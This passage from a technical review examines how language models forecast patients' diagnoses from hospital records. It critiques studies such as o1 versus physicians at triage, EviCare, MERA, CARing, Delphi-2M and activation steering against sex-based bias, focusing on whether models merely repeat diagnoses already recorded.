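| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, before the emergency physician had assessed the patient, o1 was already more than four fifths as accurate as it was at admission. This suggests that o1 wasn't mostly copying the diagnosis from doctors' notes, since it should then have done badly at triage. Its lead over each physician was also smallest at admission, when it had the most text.

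The version published in *Science* in April 2026 has 76 cases and similar results. Hoodline (2026) reports that the researchers selected the charts at random, which helps avoid the unusually clear answers that hand-picked cases tend to have. With so few cases, the size of o1's lead is uncertain. But the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its triage score is about 55%, far higher than a model could score if it could only repeat diagnoses from the notes.

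These scores are much higher than the 25% that Zhu and colleagues found at triage, but the tests were very different. The smaller models in that study got credit only if their first choice among 50 categories was correct, while o1 could list several diagnoses and get credit for a close one.

Some of o1's answers may still have repeated the record. A patient with known asthma who arrives short of breath may well be having an asthma attack, and some triage complaints include the name of the disease. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 19% of the complaints contained a diagnosis term.

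The comparison with physicians is also limited. Smithsonian Magazine reports that o1 and the two physicians worked only from written records. Doctors in an emergency department can also see how ill a patient looks and ask more questions.

Other researchers have begun to replay whole hospital stays. For its MIMIC-IV patients, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) shows a model each laboratory or scan result only from the time the hospital logged it, and hides the later course of the stay and the discharge diagnoses. However, the results still come from tests that the doctors chose. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) likens a model that gets all the findings at once to a second reader, who interprets evidence that the treating clinicians have already selected.

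### Cases the model may have seen before

Removing the diagnosis doesn't help if the case was in the model's training data. This is a particular risk with published case reports, which often describe unusual patients in enough detail to be recognizable. *MMRareBench* (2026) uses such reports to test models on rare diseases. It removes the title, abstract and conclusion, and for diagnosis questions it replaces the disease's name and synonyms with a marker. Automated checks for leaks and other faults then excluded about 30% of the candidate questions. But a model trained on the original article could still supply the missing name.

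Hospital records are less likely to be in a model's training data. Yu and colleagues chose unpublished records partly for this reason, and MIMIC's license reduces the risk by restricting access to its notes. The license also led Grundmann and colleagues to leave out commercial models, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

Testing a model on new patients would avoid the risk of leaving traces of the diagnosis in the notes, because doctors wouldn't have made the diagnosis yet. A hospital could save the model's prediction at triage for every emergency patient who arrives after the model's release, then compare it with the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirm. All the studies described here instead used records of patients whose diagnoses were already known.

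## Ways to reduce the reliance, and what they achieve

Researchers have tried to reduce repetition and shallow associations by changing a model's input, its training or how it computes its answer. Most of these changes raised some score, but a model can score higher just by better predicting which diagnoses already in the record will recur. Of the methods below that use a language model to forecast the next visit, only EviCare has a separate score for new diagnoses. That test excluded old diagnoses from the possible answers, so the result can't show that the language model learned to repeat less.

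### How EviCare builds its prompt

Zhang and colleagues combine a network trained on hospital records with a language model that they only prompt. The system works in four steps:

1. The network (BoxLM or RETAIN) scores every CCS category for the next visit, and the highest-scoring categories become candidates. About 50 candidates worked best.
2. The system ranks the patient's old diagnoses, so that the prompt starts with the ones it considers most relevant.
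3. It links each new candidate to one old diagnosis that often occurs in the same patients.
4. The language model reads the ranked history, the links and the candidates, and orders the candidates from most to least likely.

In step 2, Zhang and colleagues' formula ranks old diagnoses by the network's score for the same diagnosis at the next visit, which estimates how likely each one is to come back. They describe the ranking as a measure of how much each old diagnosis contributed to the network's prediction, but the formula does not calculate that. When the task includes old diagnoses, this step gives the language model a forecast of which ones to repeat.

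Step 3 relies on counting. Let $G(h,c)$ be the number of patients in the training data who have had both diagnosis $h$ and diagnosis $c$, and let $H$ be the patient's old diagnoses. For each new candidate $c$, the system picks the old diagnosis with the highest count:

$$h^*(c) = \arg\max_{h \in H} G(h,c)$$

Raw counts favor common diseases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a conduction disorder, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Of the 600 patients with hypertension, 60 have the disorder, the same 10% as in the whole group. Of the 50 patients with an implanted defibrillator, 40 have the disorder. For someone with both hypertension and a defibrillator, the formula picks hypertension because 60 is more than 40, although only the defibrillator is informative. Dividing each count by the number of patients with that old diagnosis would fix this.

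The formula also counts a pair of diseases the same whichever came first, and it will link almost any candidate, plausible or not, to an old diagnosis. The researchers' sample prompt, for example, links hypertension to pulmonary heart disease. They had criticized Qwen3-8B for predicting that disease without supporting evidence in the record, and a link based on counts isn't evidence either.

### What each part of EviCare adds

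Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time to Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on MIMIC-III. The last row gives BoxLM's scores without a language model.

| System | New, precision@5 | New, precision@10 | Overall, precision@10 | Overall, precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.65 | 2.76 | 47.03 | 48.61 |
| Plus BoxLM's candidates | 9.61 | 12.11 | 50.81 | 52.50 |
| Plus ranked history | 10.71 | 14.34 | 52.61 | 54.19 |
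| Plus links (full EviCare) | 21.54 | 24.41 | 51.73 | 55.05 |
| BoxLM alone | 9.79 | 16.51 | 45.44 | 51.46 |

The score on new diagnoses rises from 2.76 to 12.11 partly because the candidate list leaves out everything already in the patient's record, so the language model can't fill its answer with old diagnoses. The list prevents repetition but doesn't change the model's tendency to repeat. The candidates also reflect BoxLM's predictions about which new diseases are likely. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have given Qwen3-8B a list of every category missing from the record.

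With the candidates alone, Qwen3-8B did worse than BoxLM alone, which scored 16.51. Old diagnoses probably still took up places in BoxLM's list, as its scores in the earlier comparison suggested, so Qwen3-8B apparently ranked a cleaner list less accurately. We can't tell how much of EviCare's final 24.41 depends on the language model without a baseline that uses BoxLM's own ranking with the old diagnoses removed.

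The links raised precision@10 on new diagnoses by another 10 points. They may have given the model information about which diseases occur together in this hospital's patients, which would be useful even if the association is shallow. They may also have revealed BoxLM's ranking, if the prompt listed them in BoxLM's order or gave links only for its top choices. Researchers could test whether the content of the links matters by linking each candidate to a random old diagnosis. If precision@10 still rose to about 24, the content wouldn't matter.

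It is also unclear how many patients the counts came from. If the counts came from the full training set of about 3,800 patients, rather than just the roughly 190 used to train the networks, EviCare had far more information than the networks it outperformed.

Overall precision@10 fell from 52.61 to 51.73 when the researchers added the links. They interpret this as a trade-off for broader coverage. But precision@20 rose, and the drop in precision@10 could be due to chance, because the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

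The overall task could show whether EviCare reduces repetition, because the language model may choose old diagnoses there. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of EviCare's correct answers in that task were new diagnoses. They describe one patient with ten true categories, of which Qwen3-8B found three, including one new one, while EviCare found five, including three new ones.

EviCare's explanations for those three predictions are weaker than the predictions themselves. It attributed essential hypertension to inflammation from acute pancreatitis, but "essential" means that doctors have found no other disease causing the high blood pressure. It predicted coronary heart disease because the patient had already had a heart attack. Blocked coronary arteries cause most heart attacks, so the patient almost certainly had the disease already, even though the diagnosis was new to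 the record.

### Asking the model to reason

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model reason step by step before it answers, and self-consistency combines several of these attempts. Both barely raised Qwen3-8B's scores on new diagnoses, although Zhang and colleagues say the model had the same candidate diagnoses as EviCare.

Chain-of-thought found 3.07% of the new diagnoses and self-consistency 4.02%, which is too low to be plausible if the model was picking from a list of new candidates. EviCare found 22.12% in the same comparison, so its lists must have contained at least that many. Ten random picks from a list of 50 would find a fifth of the correct diagnoses on it, or at least 4.4% of all new diagnoses. Either reasoning made the model worse than random, or these runs used a different list, perhaps one that still included old diagnoses. The scores are therefore poor evidence that reasoning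 doesn't help.

Zhang and colleagues also criticize the chain-of-thought reasoning as generic. In their example, a patient with cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle), an irregular heartbeat and an implanted defibrillator is then diagnosed with heart failure. The chain-of-thought explanation cited the cardiomyopathy. EviCare's also cited the defibrillator, and the researchers prefer it. But cardiomyopathy is a common direct cause of heart failure, so the simpler explanation already gave a good clinical reason.

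### Training the language model to judge candidates

*Integrating Electronic Health Records and Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar hybrid but also trains the language model, Qwen3-8B. A transformer trained on patient records generates 20 candidate diagnosis codes, and Qwen3-8B labels each one "Present" or "Absent". The system then averages the two models' results, giving more weight to whichever model has been more accurate for that code.

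On MIMIC-IV, the transformer alone had a precision@10 of 41.13. Adding Qwen3-8B without further training lowered this to 40.47, while adding it after training on the hospital's records raised it to 43.86. In EviCare, by contrast, a language model without further training improved on BoxLM's overall score. BoxLM had learned from very few patients in that experiment, which left more room for improvement. However, Zhang and colleagues report that EviCare also stayed ahead when the networks had all the training data.

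Wang and colleagues report only overall scores, so the 2.7-point gain could come entirely from better decisions about old diagnoses. A "new" code can also be close to an old one. In one of their examples, the system correctly raised the probability of acute respiratory failure (code 518.81) from 0.428 to 0.813 for an 89-year-old man. It cited low blood oxygen and "other pulmonary insufficiency" (code 518.82) from his previous visit.

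The method is also slow. Each judgment takes about 5 seconds, so judging 20 candidates one at a time would take about 100 seconds. Training the language model required about 94 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Learning the codes and ranking the diseases

In *Memorize and Rank*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to forecast diagnoses without a second network. Their system, MERA, memorizes the coding system, not patients' records. They made each ICD code a single token and trained the model to give the definition for a code, the code for a definition and the disease group for a code. GPT-4 gave the right ICD-9 code for 45% of definitions, whereas MERA built on BioMistral-7B, a medical language model, got 99.6% right.

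The model then learns from patients' visits. Ordinary training rewards it for writing the next code in a list, although the order of codes within a visit has no medical meaning. Ma and colleagues instead train it to separate true diagnoses from false ones at several levels, from the whole coding system down to small groups of similar diseases. For a group $g$, of which the codes $g^+$ appear at the next visit, the loss is

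$$L_g = -\log \frac{\sum_{c \in g^+} P(c)}{\sum_{c \in g} P(c)} .$$

If acute kidney failure is the only kidney disease at the next visit, the model lowers this loss by moving probability to it from other kidney diseases. When several diagnoses in a group are correct, the model can minimize the loss by putting all the probability on the easiest one to predict, which will often be one already in the patient's record. To counter this, MERA adds another loss that pushes every true code above a cutoff, and also trains the model to complete lists that already contain some of the answers.

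MERA had a recall@20 of 49.01% on MIMIC-III, compared with 24.97% for the same BioMistral model with ordinary training and 41.29% for the best earlier network. Most of the benefit came from learning to rank, judging by tests of a version based on Llama 2. Removing the ranking loss lowered that version's recall@20 by 10.3 points, while removing the knowledge of the codes lowered it by 3.5.

None of these scores separates new from recurring diagnoses, and the ranking loss doesn't weight new diagnoses more heavily. MERA also predicted heart failure at any future visit with an AUROC of 0.908 on MIMIC-III. Ma and colleagues don't mention excluding patients who already had heart failure, so copying may have raised that score too.

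### Rewarding different diagnoses

Whether rewarding variety reduces repetition depends on what the model is repeating. In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning, which makes the outputs that earn the most reward more likely. Their system, CARing, samples 16 lines of reasoning for each patient, each ending in one diagnosis. If every correct answer earns one point, the model can earn full marks by giving the same correct diagnosis 16 times.

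CARing therefore divides the credit. If $z_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is correct and 0 when it isn't, and $c_i$ is the number of samples that gave the same answer, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{z_i}{c_i} .$$

Suppose the invented patient's true diagnoses in January are hypertension, diabetes, heart failure and acute kidney failure. If all 16 samples predict hypertension, each earns 1/16 and the total is 1. If the samples cover all four diagnoses, the total is 4. The first three were already in her record, so a model that copies them and misses the kidney failure still earns 3. The reward discourages repeating a diagnosis across samples, but it doesn't discourage copying diagnoses from the record. It could still help indirectly, since a model that has covered the old diagnoses can earn more only by finding new ones.

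The reward made the answers more varied. By the 100th training step, the 16 samples contained 2.89 different correct diagnoses on average, compared with 1.52 under the ordinary reward. The table shows the effect on test patients in MIMIC-III.

| Training | Recall@30 |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.47% |
| Ordinary reward | 34.67% |
| Reward for different diagnoses | 40.27% |
| Plus direct training on correct answers the samples missed | 46.04% |

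The new reward mostly undid the damage from the ordinary one. The larger gain came from showing the model correct answers its own samples missed. Zhang, Fang and colleagues don't report how many of the additional hits were new diagnoses.

An earlier training stage may favor recurring diagnoses over new ones. In that stage, CARing learned from reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was given the correct diagnosis but instructed not to name it unless it was already in the patient's history. The example reasoning can therefore name a recurring diagnosis but not a new one. In the researchers' worked example, the answer is a brain aneurysm recorded at the patient's first visit. Comparing CARing's recall on new and recurring diagnoses before and after this stage would show whether it has this effect.

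The training used four A800 graphics processors. At prediction time, CARing can skip the reasoning, which lowers recall@30 from 46.04% to 43.85%.

Using a newer language model may help as much as special training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a recall@20 of 37.04% when it reasoned first, though it was given only a MIMIC-III patient's past codes and had no training on the hospital's records. RETAIN scored 34.30% in the same test. In Ma and colleagues' older comparison, GPT-4 scored 21.56% and RETAIN 35.08%. RETAIN's similar scores suggest that the two tests were about equally hard. Prompted models therefore seem to have caught up with RETAIN.

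That doesn't hold in every test. In Wang and colleagues' MIMIC-IV experiment, GPT-5.2 had a precision@10 of 28.96, against 41.13 for their transformer. GPT-5.2 had to write disease names, and the researchers matched each name to one of 4,798 codes, while DeepSeek wrote the codes directly. Neither study scored new diagnoses separately.

### Training only on first diagnoses

Removing repeated diagnoses from the training data is a more direct way to stop a model from learning to repeat them. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, did this with Delphi-2M, a small transformer trained on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The data list each disease only once per person, at the age of first diagnosis, so predicting diabetes again after it has appeared never lowers the model's training error.

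Delphi-2M forecasts more than 1,000 diseases, with an average AUROC of about 0.76. The researchers compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model couldn't score well by using age and sex alone. When they hid the ten years of records before each diagnosis, the average was still 0.70. The average was 0.67 in a separate test on 1.93 million people in Denmark, with at least a year between the prediction and the diagnosis. These scores are good evidence that a model trained on health records can rank people by their risk of diseases they haven't had.

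Predicting exactly what will happen to one person is much harder. When Delphi-2M simulated people's futures from age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year, compared with 12% to 13% for a forecast based only on age and sex. A single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did from the whole disease history.

Removing repeats left other shortcuts in place. The UK Biobank combines hospital records, primary care records and people's own reports, and some participants lack one or more of these. Delphi-2M learned to recognize which sources a person's data came from. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Some of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think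 some of it is an artifact of how the UK Biobank collected its data.

They also didn't train a version on repeated diagnoses for comparison, so we don't know how much the first-diagnosis rule helped. In the closest controlled test, by Gao and colleagues, a mild penalty on repeats barely improved the AUROC for first diagnoses. A model trained under the first-diagnosis rule also can't learn to forecast a second pneumonia or heart attack, or produce the full list of diagnoses for a next visit.

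### Prompts that warn against false associations

Shallow associations need different remedies, because the wrong answer may never have been in the record. In the drug-use experiment described earlier, Sakib and colleagues tried several prompts to stop Llama 3.1 70B from inferring drug use when a patient drank or smoked. One prompt, a warning, told the model to treat each behavior separately and report only what the note stated. The table gives the share of patients with no recorded drug use whom the model wrongly labeled as current or past users.

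| Prompt | Drinking recorded | No drinking recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 points |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 points |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 points |
| Warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 points |

All the prompts reduced errors, but most did so about equally for drinkers and non-drinkers. The warning cut the error rate by 25.5 points for drinkers and 23.4 points for non-drinkers. It seems to have made the model more cautious in general but barely weakened the link between drinking and drug use. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference between the two groups by about 10 points. The prompts worked better for smoking, where the difference fell from 31 points to between 10 and 18.

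The reasoning prompt included an instruction to consider the examples provided, so it probably contained examples. If so, the fair comparison is with the three-example prompt, and reasoning lowered the error rate for drinkers to 33.8% from 48.3%, rather than from 66.2%.

Training on labeled notes did about as well with a much smaller model. It lowered the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B for drinkers from 73.1% to 32.4%, and the difference between drinkers and others from 36 to 20 percentage points. But someone has to label the notes first, whereas adding a warning takes almost no effort. False positive rates also don't count missed cases. A model that answers "none" more often will have fewer false positives but may miss drug use that the note records.

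### Steering the answer inside the model

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) correct some of a model's answers without changing the prompt or training the model. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B on hospital discharge summaries, asking whether each of 16 diseases was present. They asked each question twice about the same note, describing the patient once as male and once as female. The patient's sex shouldn't affect whether a note documents hypertension, yet the model's answer about hypertension changed for 53.5% of the notes. Across all 16 diseases, the answer changed in 25.1% of cases.

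A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers estimate how strongly each layer favors "Yes" over "No", and compare an early layer with the last one. If both favor the same answer and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method pushes the output toward that answer. If both favor "Yes" but the preference has barely grown, it pushes the output toward "No". Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged.

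Let $m_e$ be the early preference for "Yes" over "No" and $m_l$ the final one, both negative if the model prefers "No". When the two have the same sign, the correction is

$$e = \begin{cases} m_e & \text{if } |m_l| - |m_e| > \tau \\ -\max(m_e, 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The method then adds $2\alpha e$ to the model's preference for "Yes" as it writes the answer, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. When the two preferences have opposite signs, $e$ is zero.

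| Method, 16 diseases | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Prompt to use only clinical findings | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt to be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |

Steering was the only one of these methods that corrected more answers than it made wrong. The net gain was small, at 201 of about 17,200 answers, or about 1.2 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning did terribly here, although it succeeded in the drug-use study. The model here was much smaller, and the researchers counted responses without a usable answer as wrong, which may account for some of the errors.

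Steering also made the model less sensitive to the patient's sex. The share of answers that changed with it fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, so about six sevenths of the inconsistency remained. The share fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension but rose for two of the 16 diseases. Steering fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on the patient's sex and 4.9% of the others. An equal push toward the right answer corrected both kinds at nearly the same rate, so the first kind wasn't simply easier to fix. The difference in how many errors steering fixed is better evidence of a weaker association than a rise in accuracy would be.

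Steering worked better on the drug-use notes. Removing the mentions of alcohol and smoking had changed 31.7% of the model's answers, and steering reduced this to 16.8%.

Steering needs one extra pass through the model for each document, and researchers have to tune its strength for each model and dataset. It also needs access to the model's layers, which companies don't usually give users of commercial models. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions with a few fixed answers. To forecast the diagnoses at a patient's next visit this way, a hospital would have to ask about each disease separately. Nobody has tested whether steering would make a model less likely to repeat an old diagnosis, such as last winter's pneumonia.
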